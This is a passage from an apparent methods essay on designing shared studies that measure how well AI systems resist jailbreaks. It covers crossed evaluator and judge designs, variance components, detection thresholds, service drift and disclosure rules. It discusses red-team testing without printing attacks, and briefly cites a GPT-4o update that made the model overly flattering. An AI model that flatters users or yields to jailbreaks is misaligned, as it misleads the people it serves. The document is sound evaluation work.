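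Suppose four developers take part with three releases each, which makes 12 target systems. The organisers draw 20 attacks at random from a defined population and pair each one with 50 harmful requests that every system refuses when asked plainly. Four evaluators each run the whole set, and three judges score every reply. This produces 48,000 replies and 144,000 verdicts. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts for its leaderboard, so a test of this size is manageable.

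The design crosses evaluators, attacks and judges with the target systems, so every evaluator runs every attack on every system and every judge scores all the replies. If each evaluator used only its own judge, nobody could tell whether a high success rate came from a harsh judge or from evaluator settings that made the models comply more often. Releases are nested within developers, because each release belongs to only one developer. An analyst can therefore estimate a developer's effect only by averaging over its releases, and needs at least two to see how much they vary.

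Developers do not see the attacks before the test. The US standards institute NIST has started something similar for other kinds of AI tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes AITE, a voluntary scheme that scores models on blind test data. NIST is starting with a small number of models and tasks, and has warned against reading too much into the first results.

Evaluators and judges should also work without knowing which model they are testing. An intermediary can relay requests under code names and remove model names from the replies. This protects against bias from casual expectations, but it won't stop someone determined to identify the model, since Chang and colleagues could identify a training run from its responses to 50 prompts.

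### Reference items and the sources they isolate

Three additions make the results easier to interpret.

The first is a set of frozen open-weight checkpoints, hidden among the commercial systems as reference items. Each evaluator runs an identical copy, so if two evaluators get clearly different success rates from the same judges, the cause must be their software, settings or procedure. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their safety-trained models at three sizes, along with the judge's labels for each prompt, so a small reference set already exists. Those models are much weaker than commercial ones, and an evaluator's effect on a weak model's results may not carry over to a strong one, so the organisers would also want at least one well-defended checkpoint.

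The second addition is a fixed bank of labelled replies, which tests the judges alone. The bank needs enough harmful replies from every developer. With 200 from each, a miss rate of 24% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Well-defended services rarely produce harmful replies, so developers might have to supply some from versions without safeguards.

Like Chang and colleagues' two labellers, the people who label the bank could settle their disagreements by discussion before comparing their labels with the judge's. Those two labellers initially showed only moderate to good agreement on what counted as a refusal (Cohen's kappa 0.65), so the bank should also record which replies people found hard to label.

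Finally, each developer supplies a version of every release with the classifier layer off and everything else unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards for each other in 2025, so this is possible. The evaluators also send both versions harmless requests on the same subjects to measure how often each one wrongly refuses.

| Comparison | Source of variation it isolates |
|---|---|
| One evaluator repeats a run on a frozen checkpoint | Chance |
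| Several evaluators run the same frozen checkpoint | Evaluators' software, settings and procedure |
| Several judges score the same bank of replies | Judges |
| One release with its classifier layer on and off | The classifier layer |
| One hosted release in the first week and the last | Unannounced changes to the service |
| Several releases from one developer | Releases, including luck in training |
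| Averages over each developer's releases | Developers |

These comparisons do not separate the effects of pretraining from those of safety training. To do that, developers would have to supply their checkpoints from before safety training and let someone apply the same safety training to all of them. The comparisons also cannot separate a developer's skill from luck in a single release.

### The variance components

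Educational researchers have a method for planning studies like this, generalizability theory, which they developed for exams in which several people grade each student. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, describes the theory's central question as how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The researcher first runs a study to estimate the variance components, then uses them to calculate how reliable other designs would be.

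For jailbreaks, let $Y_{maej}$ be the log odds of success for attack $a$ on model $m$, when evaluator $e$ runs it and judge $j$ scores it. A simple version of the model is

$$Y_{maej} = \mu + M_m + A_a + E_e + J_j + (MA)_{ma} + (ME)_{me} + (MJ)_{mj} + \varepsilon_{maej}.$$

$A$ is the general strength of an attack, and $E$ and $J$ are the general harshness of an evaluator and a judge. In a crossed design these terms cancel out of the ranking, but the three interactions do not. The last term, the residual, contains chance and any more complicated interactions.

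If the study averages over $n_a$ attacks, $n_e$ evaluators and $n_j$ judges, the error variance that affects the ranking is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \frac{\sigma_{ME}^2}{n_e} + \frac{\sigma_{MJ}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n_a n_e n_j}, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}.$$

Reliability ranges from 0, where the measured differences between the models are all noise, to 1, where a new study with different attacks, evaluators and judges would find the same differences.

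Suppose the variance between models is 1.0, the model-by-attack variance 0.6, the model-by-evaluator variance 0.2, the model-by-judge variance 0.1 and the residual 0.5. These numbers are invented. With five attacks, one evaluator and one judge, the error variance is

$$\frac{0.6}{5} + \frac{0.2}{1} + \frac{0.1}{1} + \frac{0.5}{5} = 0.52,$$

and the reliability is $1/1.52$, or about 0.66. The table shows what happens when the organisers add more of each.

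| Attacks | Evaluators | Judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 0.90 |

Going from one evaluator to four helps most, even though the model-by-attack variance is three times the model-by-evaluator variance. Using five attacks already averages out much of the model-by-attack variance, but using a single evaluator leaves all of the model-by-evaluator variance in place. Four evaluators with five attacks do about as well as one evaluator with unlimited attacks.

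Extra judges help less in this example but require much less work, because they can score existing replies. The formula slightly overstates their value because chance variation in a reply affects the scores of all three judges who read it, so adding judges does not shrink that part of the residual. In the worst case, where the whole residual comes from this variation, the last row falls from 0.90 to 0.89 and the second row from 0.72 to 0.69.

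### How large the components are in practice

Nobody has published all of these components for jailbreak tests, but related studies suggest that the invented numbers could be too optimistic.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the interaction between systems and judges on benchmarks of general helpfulness. The study used 350,000 verdicts, mostly on 42 systems built from 14 models, and nine language-model judges. With a single judge, reliability cannot rise above

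$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MJ}^2},$$

however many questions the benchmark contains. In the invented example this ceiling is 0.91. On MT-Bench, a well-known chatbot benchmark, Anand put it at 0.60 for the full panel and 0.80 for the six current models in it. The panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, so the higher figure is the better guide to what a careful evaluator would get.

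The scoring instructions mattered more than the number of judges. On MT-Bench questions, Anand's generic scale of 0 to 5 would have needed 18 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8. With the benchmark's own instructions, a scale of 1 to 10, and some reference answers, three judges were enough. Jailbreak evaluators could give judges a description of what a harmful answer to each request would contain, as FAR.AI did.

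Judges agreed even better when they only had to pick the better of two replies. The ceiling rose to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. Evaluators could show judges each pair of replies in both orders and rank models by how much help they give. This ranking would not provide an attack success rate, because a judge can prefer one of two harmless replies.

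Judges can differ greatly in how strictly they rate safety. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed ratings from MLCommons' general safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the interaction between judges and individual replies for another 16.7%. If every judge scored every model, the differences in overall strictness would not affect the ranking, but they would still change each model's reported success rate. A study can therefore rank models reliably and leave their actual success rates very uncertain.

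The choice of test can matter more than all of this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) scored five models on four safety benchmarks, using four kinds of software around the model. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the variance. If attacks interact with models as strongly as benchmarks do, the assumed model-by-attack variance of 0.6 is too low, and the organisers should spend more of their budget on a wide range of attacks. A small pilot study would show whether they do.

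### From models to developers

The reliability of 0.90 is for ranking models. Developers are harder to rank because each developer's releases differ from one another. Suppose that, of a total model variance of 1.0, 0.7 lies between developers and 0.3 between releases from the same developer. With one release per developer, the reliability of the developer ranking is $0.7/(0.7+0.3+0.115)$, or 0.63, even with 20 attacks, four evaluators and three judges.

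Three releases per developer raise it to between 0.76 and 0.83. The higher figure applies if evaluators' and judges' errors differ from release to release and partly average out. The lower figure applies if the errors repeat across a developer's releases, for example because a judge misreads the style that developer's models share. Three releases built on the same pretraining run count as fewer than three independent releases.

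### When to call a gap real

Reliability is a poor basis for the decision itself because it depends on how much the tested models happen to differ. Anand recommends a quantity that avoids this problem, the minimum detectable difference, which works like the 28-point threshold in the earlier example with three evaluators:

$$\text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}.$$

Anand could estimate it to within about 7%, but the uncertainty in the variance between systems was over 100%. Anand also found 17 papers that reported improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than the benchmark's minimum detectable difference.

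In the invented example, the small study has a minimum detectable difference (MDD) of 2.0 on the log-odds scale, so it can detect a difference between two models only if one's odds of failing are at least about 7.4 times the other's. If the safer model fails on 10% of attempts, the other must fail on at least 45%. With 20 attacks, four evaluators and three judges, the required odds ratio drops to 2.6, and the other model must fail on at least 22% of attempts.

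The name "minimum detectable difference" is a little misleading, because a study would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. The larger study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap when the true odds differ by a factor of about 3.8.

A reasonable rule would call a gap between two models real if it meets four conditions:

1. The organisers wrote down the estimand, the comparison and the smallest gap that would matter before anyone ran an attack.
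2. The gap exceeds the minimum detectable difference, calculated with all the variance components and not just sampling noise.
3. The gap keeps its direction when the analyst leaves out each evaluator and each judge in turn.
4. Correcting each model's score for the judges' errors on that developer's replies does not remove the gap.

The second condition needs to be stricter when the study compares many models. Four models form six pairs, and a standard correction for six comparisons raises the factor from 2.6 to about 3.6.

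A comparison of two developers, rather than two models, should also account for variation between each developer's releases. With three releases each and the invented variances, the odds of failure must differ by a factor of about 4.3 to be distinguishable from noise. If one developer's releases fail on 10% of attempts, the other's must fail on about 32%. A gap as large as the one between Grok 4.5 and the best models in FAR.AI's test would probably be big enough, but many of the differences of a few percentage points on public leaderboards would be too small.

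### Models that never fail

A success rate of zero has no finite log odds, so models that no attack has broken need separate rules.

When no attempt succeeds against a model, the report should give an upper limit on the success rate instead of zero. After $n$ independent tries without a success, the 95% limit is roughly $3/n$. In the proposed study each release gets 4,000 attempts, which suggests a limit of 0.075% if every attempt counts as independent. But those attempts use only 20 attacks, and an attack that works on one request often works on others too. The limit on the share of all attacks that would work is therefore about 14%. A careful report would include both limits, with an explanation of what each one covers.

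Two models with zero successes are tied, even if one faced more attempts and so has a lower upper limit. When only one model has zero, a cautious rule is to treat the gap as real if the other model's interval lies entirely above the zero model's upper limit. The results of FAR.AI's random attacks meet this condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 18 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attacks give an interval that starts at about 1.1%, while the interval for zero in 1,000 ends just below 0.4%. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but a second evaluator has yet to repeat the test.

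Evaluators also need to show that they would have noticed a successful attack. They can run the same attacks on a reference checkpoint with a known weakness, and slip replies from the labelled bank into the judges' queue. If the attacks fail on the weak checkpoint or the judges miss the planted replies, finding zero successes is only weak evidence that the tested model resists the attacks.

The last step is to give human experts a fixed number of hours to adapt their attacks and to report how long the model withstood them. This step is needed because fixed attacks can show that a model is weak but not that it is secure. Timm and colleagues apply this reasoning to their Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a pass-or-fail test based on known attacks. They say a model that fails the test definitely lacks up-to-date protection, while one that passes may still be insecure.

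### Services that change during the test

The design assumes that a target system stays the same while four evaluators test it, but hosted services often change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering, then withdrew the update within four days. The model kept the same name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

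OpenAI attaches a code to replies, meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the six names, including the dated versions, was stable enough to identify one system. A new code doesn't necessarily mean that the model's resistance to jailbreaks has changed, but an outside evaluator can't tell whether it has.

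*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Evaluators should therefore run the reference checkpoints on their own computers, since a hosted copy may change too.

That method needs the probabilities behind each word, which most services do not provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduced one that needs only the text. It finds prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, then repeats them regularly. Even a small change to the model shifts how often each output appears. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method, and the researchers tried it on 131 hosted models. It may still miss a new classifier that reacts only to harmful requests.

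The organisers can reduce this problem by having all the evaluators work in the same short period and send requests to the 12 systems in random order. They can also repeat a few attacks on the first and last days. If the attacks' success rate changes on a service but not on the reference checkpoints, the service probably changed. Ristea and Mavroudis also suggest cryptographic attestation, in which the developer's infrastructure produces proof of which configuration is running. That would be stronger evidence, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

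The software between the evaluator and the model can hide noise by returning stored replies. When Anand first asked judges to score the same replies again, the service returned a stored copy of the earlier answer 99.8% of the time. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the repeated response codes. Evaluators who repeat a jailbreak attempt need to check that the model generated a new reply.

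### Patches, bans and dangerous answers

Once an evaluator sends an attack to a developer's service, the attack is no longer fully secret, because the developer can see it in the logs. Developers also patch their systems against attacks that become widely known. If one evaluator reported its findings in the first week, the others would be testing a patched system. All the evaluators should therefore finish before anyone reports, and then inform every developer on the same day. The organisers can keep some attacks unused for the next round. Waiting leaves the weakness open for longer, so early disclosure would be better for a severe one, even if the organisers then have to discard later results for that system.

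Evaluators can also lose their accounts. Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warned that companies' terms of service and their enforcement discourage good-faith safety research. According to VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor*, the paper mentions suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* summarises the proposed remedy, in which companies would voluntarily promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow established rules for disclosing weaknesses, and not to close their accounts.

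Protected accounts could bias the test if the developer treats them differently from ordinary ones. Evaluators could check for this by sending a small share of the attacks from ordinary accounts and comparing the results.

Successful attacks on weapons questions produce text that nobody should publish, so others cannot easily check the verdicts. UK AISI describes a Canadian proposal for selective disclosure, in which evaluators explain their methods openly but withhold hazardous datasets and jailbreak details. The organisers of the proposed study could similarly publish every verdict, setting and line of analysis code, but let only vetted evaluators read the replies. Before testing, they could also publish a cryptographic hash of the attack set, a short code that would change if anyone altered the attacks. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had swapped attacks after seeing the results.

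### Few developers and shared tools

Only a handful of companies build leading models, which limits how precisely any study can estimate the variance between developers. With four developers, the 95% interval for that variance runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* had this problem with five or six models. Three versions of its analysis gave reliabilities of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, and every interval included zero.

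The study can therefore compare these four companies with each other, which is what most readers want, but it should not try to estimate how much AI developers differ in general. The minimum detectable difference still works for comparing the four because it does not depend on the variance between developers.

A less visible obstacle is that evaluators may not be independent. If all four use the same testing software and the same attack settings, they will make some of the same mistakes, and their agreement will look more convincing than it is. With a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the evaluator part of the error variance becomes

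$$\frac{\sigma_{ME}^2}{n_e}\left[1 + (n_e - 1)\rho\right].$$

With four evaluators and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.125 instead of 0.05. The four then equal 1.6 independent evaluators, and the reliability of the model ranking drops from 0.90 to 0.84. The results would not reveal the problem, because a mistake that all the evaluators share looks like a property of the model.

In a separate test with five open-weight judge models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. Three judges from one company therefore provide less of a check than three from different companies. At least one evaluator should write its own testing software, and people should label a sample of replies from every developer's model.

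### What the 2026 guidance covers

Government institutes published guidance in 2026 that already includes several parts of this design. The most detailed is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which the Network completed in July for outside organisations that run automated tests. The Network asks evaluators to:

- use the same scoring criteria and judges for every model;
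- record the model version, the provider and whether safeguards were on or off;
- keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge;
- check the judge against people's verdicts, and consider using several judges;
- keep the final test items separate from those used to adjust the method;
- report the uncertainty in the results.

An evaluator who followed this advice would avoid many of the mistakes that make jailbreak results hard to compare. But the Network explicitly leaves out red-team testing, even automated tests of refusals, and does not cover how to interpret results. Its advice is also meant for a single evaluator, and does not describe how several evaluators could test the same systems to find out how much their results differ.

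Two of the Network's recommendations could cause problems in a jailbreak study. The Network recommends common software such as Inspect and Moonshot because it reduces programming errors. This helps each evaluator, but evaluators who use the same software are more likely to share the errors that remain. The Network also suggests checking that results roughly match the developer's own scores, in case a provider is serving a faulty copy of the model. But an evaluator who kept adjusting a jailbreak test until it matched the developer's figure would no longer provide an independent check. Reference checkpoints would be a safer way to find faults.

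The Network built on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, so agreement between the two documents is not independent support for either. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of tests later. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends comparable procedures, confidence intervals or standard errors, and claims limited to what the benchmark measured.

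Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as naming two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's replies and the choice of test items. That list omits evaluators and judges, so it appears too narrow for comparing developers. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend splitting the variance into its sources. They run each task five times, which shows whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. They also want evaluators to release full transcripts, which would be unsafe for successful jailbreaks on weapons questions.

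The statistical tools already exist. The mixed models that NIST recommends in AI 800-3 could include effects for evaluators and judges. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar framework for data with several levels, such as releases within developers. But there is no agreement on how to use these tools across organisations. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) lists how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations among the questions that NIST's AI centre considers open.

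The Network's members are the obvious organisers for a first study, because they have already run three joint exercises. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed how to test whole systems, not just models, as unresolved. Singapore's institute has since published suggestions on this. The Network plans to focus next on AI agents, so official guidance on comparing jailbreak results between evaluators may take longer.
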